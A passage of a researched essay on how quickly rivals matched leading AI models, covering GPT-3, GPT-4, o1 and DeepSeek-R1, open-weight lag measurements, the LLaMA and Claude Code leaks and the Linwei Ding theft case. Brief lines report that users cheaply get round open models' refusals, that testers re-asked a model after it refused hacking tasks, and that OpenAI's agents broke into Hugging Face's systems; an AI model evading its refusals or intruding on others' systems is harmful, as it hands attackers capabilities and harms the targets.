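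The next obstacle was skill, which could partly replace money. With a computing budget of about $10 million, a team needed only about four people with two years of combined experience in training large language models. A team with $2 million had to avoid all but a few mistakes, and only the top three to seven laboratories had people and machines good enough to work within that budget.

Google and DeepMind already had the machines, data and engineers. Cottier thought they lacked only the knowledge of how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably models would improve with size. He guessed that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have discovered one of these things in about six months, though anywhere from one to 18 months was plausible. So publication may have saved the best-equipped rivals months rather than years.

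Technical details mattered more to weaker groups. EleutherAI saved about a month by adopting OpenAI's published training settings. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but Meta by only about two weeks.

### GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, rivals could see what it did but not how OpenAI had built it. In December, Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra and presented it as the better model. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini, using a procedure that drew on 32 attempts at each question. Under the usual procedure, which had produced GPT-4's 86.4%, Gemini scored 83.7%.

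Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, is a better candidate for the first model to match GPT-4. Within weeks it had overtaken the newest version of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. By the end of 2024, the programmer Simon Willison counted 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on the same site.

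A count by training compute gives a similar picture. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that took at least 10²⁵, or roughly half as many. They came from 12 developers:

- seven American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection;
- three Chinese companies: ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei;
- Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia.

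Seven of OpenAI's eleven followers had a model that matched or exceeded GPT-4's estimated compute. Many of the estimates are rough, and those that Epoch inferred from test scores are typically off by a factor of about two. Another 22 models might belong on the list.

The list also leaves out followers that needed less compute, such as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 performed about as well on many tests as GPT-4o, an improved successor to GPT-4. Based on DeepSeek's published figures, training V3 took about a sixth as much compute as training the original GPT-4.

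Rivals may reach the next tenfold step in training compute about as quickly. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The model wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering, in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. On the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

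OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o1 to reason, and that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. It also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, but withheld the algorithm, the rewards and the data. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full version.

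DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released the o1 preview, and the finished R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for the latest o1.

DeepSeek's main problem had been to work out what to reward. Outsiders had suggested that OpenAI used a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or searched through many possible steps as a chess program does. DeepSeek tried both ideas and could not make either work well at scale. It succeeded with a simpler procedure:

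1. Collect problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics questions and coding tasks.
2. Let the model write several solutions to each problem.
3. Reward the solutions with correct answers, and add a small reward for using the required format.
4. Adjust the weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

In the last step, each solution gets a score of (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six were correct, each correct one would score only about +0.58, so the model learns most from rare successes.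 DeepSeek published this method in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared.

DeepSeek first applied the procedure to V3's base model without giving it worked examples of long reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds of training.

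Another Chinese company, Moonshot, presented a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Moonshot had also built its model without step-by-step grading or tree search. Google and the Chinese company Alibaba had released early reasoning models before the end of 2024.

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining its method and failed attempts, but not the training data or code. Small replications followed within days. On 24 January, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a model with three billion weights had learned to check and revise its attempts at a number puzzle, in an experiment that cost less than $30. A day later, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported doubling a small model's AIME score to 33% with only 8,000 training problems.

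These experiments confirmed that the method worked, but none produced a rival to R1. Part of the gain may have come from abilities the models already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that the model used in Hong Kong improved substantially at mathematics even when they rewarded its answers at random.

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Even if it did, the replications suggest that other developers could use the basic method without such data.

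### Comparing the lags

| Original | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Rivals probably matched o1 quickly because the last stage of training was cheap. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training of V3, its base model. A company that already had a strong base model mainly needed the right idea. To match GPT-4, most followers had to get far more chips and learn to train a much larger model.

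Release dates can make the followers look closer than they were. Claude 3 Opus came out 19 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, although Anthropic must also have had Opus for some time before releasing it. And a follower can match a model that the leader has already surpassed. A month before R1 came out, OpenAI announced o3, which solved 96.7% of the AIME problems.

### Two near-ties

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, which the contest's own graders had confirmed. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

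Because the contest takes place once a year, companies that reach gold-medal level several months apart can appear to arrive together. Still, others followed quickly. Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got solutions to five problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already available to the public, by having it check and revise its drafts and giving it a general hint on two of the problems. In November, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

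The second near-tie was in finding weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models, but they did not publish their methods or the exact dates. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic found a flaw in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) gives the same months but no source.

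If those dates are right, the lag was at most two months. But it is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers knew about Anthropic's finding when they made theirs. If they did, they had the great advantage of knowing there was something to find.

The two companies appear to expect others to find the weaknesses too. They pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and they moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems to the first half of 2027. With their announcement, they also let every other laboratory know that such weaknesses exist.

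### How much it helps to know that something is possible

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up its followers, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. One reason is that a public success attracts more people to the problem. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of solving it in a given year. A single team would need more than 13 years for an even chance. If news of a success brings in 30 teams, the chance that at least one solves it within a year is 79%.

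One developer's success also makes it easier for rivals to get funding for a large attempt, as Hiroshima did for the Soviet bomb program. Google could have trained something like GPT-3 earlier, but it had less reason to spend the money before OpenAI showed what such a model could do.

Rivals with that knowledge still have to build the system. Everyone could use GPT-4 from March 2023, but Google and Anthropic, with plenty of money and experience, needed most of a year to match it. Rivals also still have to find the right method, as DeepSeek's failed experiments show. They would therefore probably follow an AGI within months if it needed only a new training method that worked on models they already had. They could take years if it needed ten times as much computing power as any of them possessed, even if they knew exactly what to build.

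### Methods that move with people

A follower can also hire people who have already built the system it wants to match. Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's lead author, and Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's research on how models improve with size, helped found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic, which matched GPT-4 in a year, therefore did not have to learn how to train GPT-3 from published papers.

Musk's xAI recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. Less than two years after its founding, it trained Grok-3 with more computing power than Epoch had estimated for any earlier model. xAI needed money for chips to do this, but a team of beginners would probably have wasted much of it. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on the reinforcement learning behind o1.

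California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the law does little to slow such moves there. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used such contracts in Britain, some lasting up to a year. A year is long compared with the time rivals needed to match o1, although one researcher's absence would not stop others from working out the same method.

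DeepSeek did not recruit on a large scale from the leading American companies. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from abroad. Many were recent graduates of Chinese universities. Published research, a large supply of chips and experience from its own earlier models were enough for DeepSeek to match o1 in four months.

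## The LLaMA leak and the growth of open-weight models

Rivals had to train their own models to match GPT-3, GPT-4 or o1. In March 2023 an anonymous forum user posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, which let people use a fairly good model without training one. Within four weeks people had it running on laptops and had turned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars. But the leak did not enable any of them to train a successor. Companies with large computing budgets trained the open-weight models that later came close to the frontier, and chose to give the weights away. By most measurements in 2026, the best of these models were three to eight months behind the best closed ones.

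### Four weeks in 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta's paper reported that the 13-billion-weight model did better than GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than ten times the size. Meta sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent link to LLaMA on the forum 4chan. Torrents let people download a file from each other's computers, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests but could not recall the copies.

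On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a MacBook. It rounded each of the model's weights from 16 bits to 4, which shrank the smallest version from about 13 gigabytes to 4 and made its answers only slightly worse. Within days a hobbyist had that version running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, though it took about ten seconds to produce each word or part of a word.

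LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. On 13 March, a team at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that could. The team collected 52,000 instructions and answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison, team members preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as those of the OpenAI model. As academics, they could have applied to Meta for the weights, so Alpaca might have existed without the leak. The leak mattered more to others who wanted to repeat the experiment.

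A few days later another programmer, Eric Wang, showed how to do so in a few hours on a single gaming graphics card. He used low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If a layer of the model is a grid of *d* × *d* weights, the correction is the product of a *d* × *r* grid and an *r* × *d* grid. In the smallest LLaMA, *d* is 4,096, so with *r* = 8 the correction to one grid requires learning 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

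On 30 March researchers from several American universities released Vicuna. For about $300, they had trained the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Based on GPT-4's ratings, they reported that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but they called the evaluation unscientific.

These costs cover only the last step. According to Meta's paper, training the smallest LLaMA model took 82,432 hours of chip time. Alpaca's extra training took 24 hours of chip time (eight chips for three hours). Meta therefore did more than 99.9% of the computing behind Alpaca.

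### What people could and could not do with the weights

Anyone who had the weights could run LLaMA on private data without Meta's knowledge, and Meta could not cut them off. They could also adapt it, as the Alpaca and Vicuna teams did. The original LLaMA had few safeguards to remove. Later models refuse some requests, but users can usually get round the refusals cheaply, as with Llama 2. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more recent Chinese model, sometimes refused hacking tasks in the institute's tests, the testers asked again.

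The weights were much less help with training the next model. Training the largest LLaMA had taken about three weeks on 2,048 advanced chips. People who wanted to train their own version worked from Meta's published paper instead of the leaked file. In April 2023 a group led by the company Together rebuilt the training data from the paper's description. In June researchers at Berkeley released OpenLLaMA, which they had trained from scratch on chips that Google provided. It roughly matched the original after three and a half months, but only in the smaller sizes.

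### "We have no moat"

On 4 May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google, under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Sernau argued that outsiders with LLaMA had solved in weeks problems that Google still considered open, such as running a language model on a phone. Experiments were cheap enough that thousands of people could build on one another's improvements, while Google took months to train each giant model. He doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good. He thought Meta was the clear winner because developers around the world were working on its model for free. He urged Google to publish more of its own work.

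Three years later, SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well open-weight models had done. It gave each model a combined score on four tests typical of the period, with the best model set at 100. Llama 2, which Meta released two months after the memo appeared, scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo was Llama 3.1, in July 2024. It was hardly the product of cheap experiments, since training it took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than GPT-4 took.

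As Sernau predicted, free models have kept catching up with what the leading companies had sold a year or so before. He also predicted that customers would stop paying, which has not happened so far. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025, when it released Claude Code to the general public.

### From a leak to a policy

In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They said Meta had released LLaMA with few protections and should have expected it to spread. As an example of the danger, they wrote that LLaMA, when asked, produced a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused.

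Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone, including for commercial use. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed permission. In a 2024 essay Zuckerberg explained that Meta lost little by giving its models away, because it did not earn its money by selling access to them, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's models. He also argued that keeping weights closed would not keep them from hostile states, because those states are good at stealing them.

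Meta did not keep to this policy for all its models. Epoch AI (2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. By then Chinese companies published the strongest open-weight models. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the US government, had already noted that a growing number of Chinese models were reaching the open-weight frontier.

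### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to find when a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026) and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) use CAISI's own set of tests, and the British institute also uses its own. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's method to hacking skills alone.

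| Source | Skills | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
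| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from how each source decides that a follower has caught up. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, the four-month lag for 2026 would become six months. Similarly, Epoch rated Llama 3.1 level with the best closed model when it came out, while Raschka, who requires an equal score, puts it 71 days behind.

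The lag also depends on when it is measured, because the gap grows every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

The choice of tests makes the largest difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some were private, so no developer could have trained a model on those questions. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a public set of mathematics problems but lost by 44% to 60% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

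CAISI combined such results using a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when θ is higher by 1. CAISI fitted these values to 35 models and 16 tests, giving equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and software engineering.

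An analysis of 17 tests in 2026 suggests that V4 Pro was not unusual. In steps of about five percentage points on each test, the analysis measured how long after a closed model an open-weight model first reached the same score. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It may be shorter on public tests because developers of open-weight models train for them or leave test questions in their training data. Faulty hosting could also explain some of the difference. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, so that the developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured copy scores lower. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own scores.

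### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of web-page coding, and cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

How far K3 was behind the US frontier depends on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag on two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's main index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, K3 scored between two OpenAI models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

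Short coding problems and agentic tasks make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 was strong in both. Epoch's index accounts for each test's difficulty and includes advanced mathematics, where K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests included no serious mathematics or hacking. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the tests but Fable 5 on only 12.

K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. It never gained full control by running code of its own choice, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten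 attempts, which no open-weight model in the institutes' earlier tests is reported to have done.

K3 is also much harder to run at home than LLaMA was. Its 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, about 350 times the memory the smallest LLaMA needed on a laptop. Most people who want to use a model this large have to rent it from a company with the right machines, so chips limit the number of independent users even when the weights are free.

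### Whether the lag is shrinking

The evidence is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods, each beginning with a closed model, and find that open-weight models matched that model in about half the time they had needed in the period before. They took eight and a half months to match o1 and just under five to match Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-R1 had matched o1 on one mathematics exam after four months, but not on the wider set of tests used in the study. The trend rests on only three periods, each with its own tests, which the researchers chose partly by personal taste.

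AISI also found that open-weight models lagged in hacking by less than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. It ran its tests too early to show whether these models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Barry's later figure of six to seven months and K3's poor results suggest that they did not repeat it quickly.

Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. This is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the earlier estimate had a margin of error of about one to five months and Epoch calculated the two averages somewhat differently. But the analysis of public and private tests also found that the lag had grown since DeepSeek-R1.

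A forecast from June 2026 shows how misleading a single index can be. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. It then repeated the exercise for 18 separate tests, on which the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. The first forecast came fairly close on the main index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it appeared in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But on 3 December, Raschka still measured a lag of three months on the index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

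### Models that only their makers can use

All these figures compare published models, so they leave out whatever the leading companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got Fable 5 on 9 June, and scaling01 estimates that it is about equally capable. A follower that matched Fable 5 would therefore be up to three and a half months further behind Anthropic than the release dates suggest. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays aren't new, since OpenAI held GPT-4 back for even longer. If the delay stays about the same, the figures still show whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but they understate its length.

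The measurements also show only how long ago the leaders could do what the best open-weight model can do now, but someone worried about a first AGI wants to know how long the leaders' newest abilities will stay exclusive. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The wait may be shorter, because on the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by early November, seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement.

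Some of the speed may come from distillation. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese companies of training on millions of exchanges with its models. The lag might be longer if the leaders could prevent this.

### Open release and the number of developers

People who favour open release point out that it lets many more organisations work with advanced AI. AISI, which warns about the risks, also notes that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a special task, and rely on it without fear that the developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires the weights. The teams in Berkeley and Hong Kong were able to repeat DeepSeek's reasoning method within days because they started from models that Alibaba had published.

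But like the LLaMA leak, this creates far more people who use and adapt existing models than people who develop new frontier models. Whether it speeds up or slows frontier development is uncertain. More people can contribute improvements, which the leaders can adopt. But a cheap model that is nearly as good makes it harder for the leaders to charge high prices, and Axios argued that K3 weakened the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Anthropic's rising revenue suggests that this pressure has not yet been strong enough to slow the leaders.

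The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government objected to them in June 2026, but Moonshot could not withdraw K3, because anyone can now have a copy. The developer also can no longer watch for misuse or ban a user. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. That time can be short. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

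Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

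A developer can also try to publish a model without its most dangerous skills. Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the data is probably harder to reverse than a trained refusal, because the user would have to teach the model the missing skills. It would do little to limit an AGI, which could presumably learn them by itself.

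Restricting open release in one country would not achieve much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was six months behind the frontier, while the best Chinese one was three months behind. If American companies had published nothing, the strongest open-weight model would have been the same. An AGI could spread in the same way even if its first developer kept the weights secret, once any follower matched it and published the weights of its own model.

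## The Claude Code leak and the theft of AI secrets

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Thousands of people copied it before the company could take it down. The code did not include the model's weights, so the people who copied it could not run the model themselves, as those who downloaded LLaMA could. The known thefts of AI secrets have involved documents, designs and conversations, and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights.

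### How the source got out

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer and sends requests to a Claude model on remote servers. Users install it from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Before a release, a tool compresses the program into a form that computers can run but people can hardly read. The tool can also produce a source map, a file that links the compressed version to the original so that developers can trace errors. Companies normally keep source maps private.

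Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a 59.8-megabyte source map, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026). Anyone could use it to get the complete original source code, about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the leak and posted about it on X.

Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by a company that sells a competing tool, points to a known bug in Bun, the software that Claude Code is built on. The bug had been reported on 11 March and was still open when the leak happened. BeyondMachines instead blames packaging settings that failed to exclude the file. Both could be right, since Bun may have produced the source map and the settings then let it through. Anthropic had bought Bun in late 2025, so it was responsible for Bun as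 well as the settings. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the company had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

### Counting the copies

Most of the copying took place on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy that a user makes there with one click, and a star is a bookmark. The published counts range widely:

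| What was counted | Stars | Forks or repositories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copies, within hours | 1,100 | 1,900 forks | BeyondMachines |
| Copies made before Anthropic removed the code | – | more than 40,000 forks | *Inside Claude Code* |
| One copy, about a day later | 84,000 | 82,000 forks | The Hacker News (2026) |
| Repositories that GitHub disabled | – | about 8,100 | Kilo |
| A rewrite in Python | 105,000 | – | Kilo |

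The first three rows could show one count growing over time. The fourth is harder to reconcile with them. Anthropic sent GitHub takedown requests under US copyright law, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories (project folders) within hours. If the takedown had included the most popular copy and all its forks, the number would have been ten times higher. Either most of the forks survived, or the larger counts belonged to a project that GitHub left alone, such as a rewrite.

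Some of the 8,100 were not copies of the leak. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked 512,000 Lines of Claude Code Source* reports that the requests also hit developers who had forked Anthropic's own public repository, which held only documentation and examples. These figures don't measure how many people read or used the code, but they do show that it had spread too far for Anthropic to recall it.

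### Rewrites in other languages

A developer named Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to rewrite Claude Code in Python. The project, claw-code, gained 50,000 GitHub stars in about two hours, though the stars don't show that it worked as well as the original. A Rust version followed. Compaq, by comparison, had needed nine months to make its PC compatible with IBM's.

Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, thought that copyright probably did not apply to a rewrite in another programming language. That is doubtful if the rewriter worked from the leaked text, because copyright also covers translations. Compaq's lawyers kept anyone who had seen IBM's code from working on the new program, and there is no such separation when the same AI reads the original and writes the copy.

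Anthropic's copyright claim may be weak for a different reason. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that Claude Code wrote all of his recent contributions to it. US courts have refused copyright for works with no human author, so parts of the program may have no copyright protection.

### What rivals could learn

Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model. Nolan notes that some of the product's abilities come from the harness rather than the model, and that a competitor could study the code to improve its own harness. According to BeyondMachines, the code contained about 40 tools, each with its own permission checks. It also showed how Anthropic organises the agent's memory and gets several agents to work together.

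Kilo repeats an estimate that only 1.6% of the code deals directly with the model, and concludes that the product is more than the model. The percentage depends on what one counts, since BeyondMachines describes a module of about 46,000 lines, or 9% of the total, that handles all calls to the model and coordinates the work. The number of lines is also a poor measure of value.

The leak also revealed some of Anthropic's plans. Developers found 44 switches for unreleased features, including voice commands and agents that work in the background. They also found decoys meant to spoil the training data of anyone who copied Claude's answers. The decoys are less useful now that rivals know about them.

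The largest competitors probably gained least. OpenAI and Google already had working harnesses and could read each other's code, since both had published the source of their command-line coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Small teams had more to learn. On a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, the most popular discussion of the leak was about building similar agents with open-weight models. The RAND report on algorithmic insights warned about this kind of spread.

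Nobody has published evidence that the leak had a lasting effect on a competing product. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a company that used the code would have legal reasons to keep quiet, and coding agents were improving quickly anyway. The leak did not visibly hurt Anthropic either. Commentators worried about its plan to sell shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, but the company went ahead in November. Anthropic has also kept developing the original code, so the leaked version went out of date, as copies of Bitcoin did.

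### Source code from finished programs

Outsiders can now rebuild a company's source code even if it never leaks. 404 Media reported in October 2026, in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. Mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products also appeared.

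Games suit this kind of work because an AI agent can check its result automatically against the original, as TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids*. The agent rewrites a piece of the game, compares it with the original piece, and tries again until they match. A harness such as Claude Code is harder to test because the model's answers vary between runs. But its developers send the whole program to every customer, so a determined rival could probably have worked out much of Claude Code even without the source map.

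AI models are less exposed because customers of a closed model receive only its answers, while the weights and training code stay on the developer's servers. A rival has to break in or get help from an insider to obtain them.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an AI company took place at Google, which Linwei Ding joined as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He moved the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two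 weeks later.

The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but they contained no model. They could still be valuable to a Chinese company, because American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and it may have to design its own. But someone would have had to manufacture the chips, just as the Soviet Union had to build the factories that its stolen documents described. The prosecutors described plans and presentations to investors but no finished machine.

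A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* adds that Ding's known links were to Chinese companies, which the law does not treat as the Chinese state.

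On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried up to ten years. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing.

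The theft's lack of sophistication is worrying for Google. An engineer with no evident training as a spy copied confidential files for about a year and still worked there months later.

### When staff change employers

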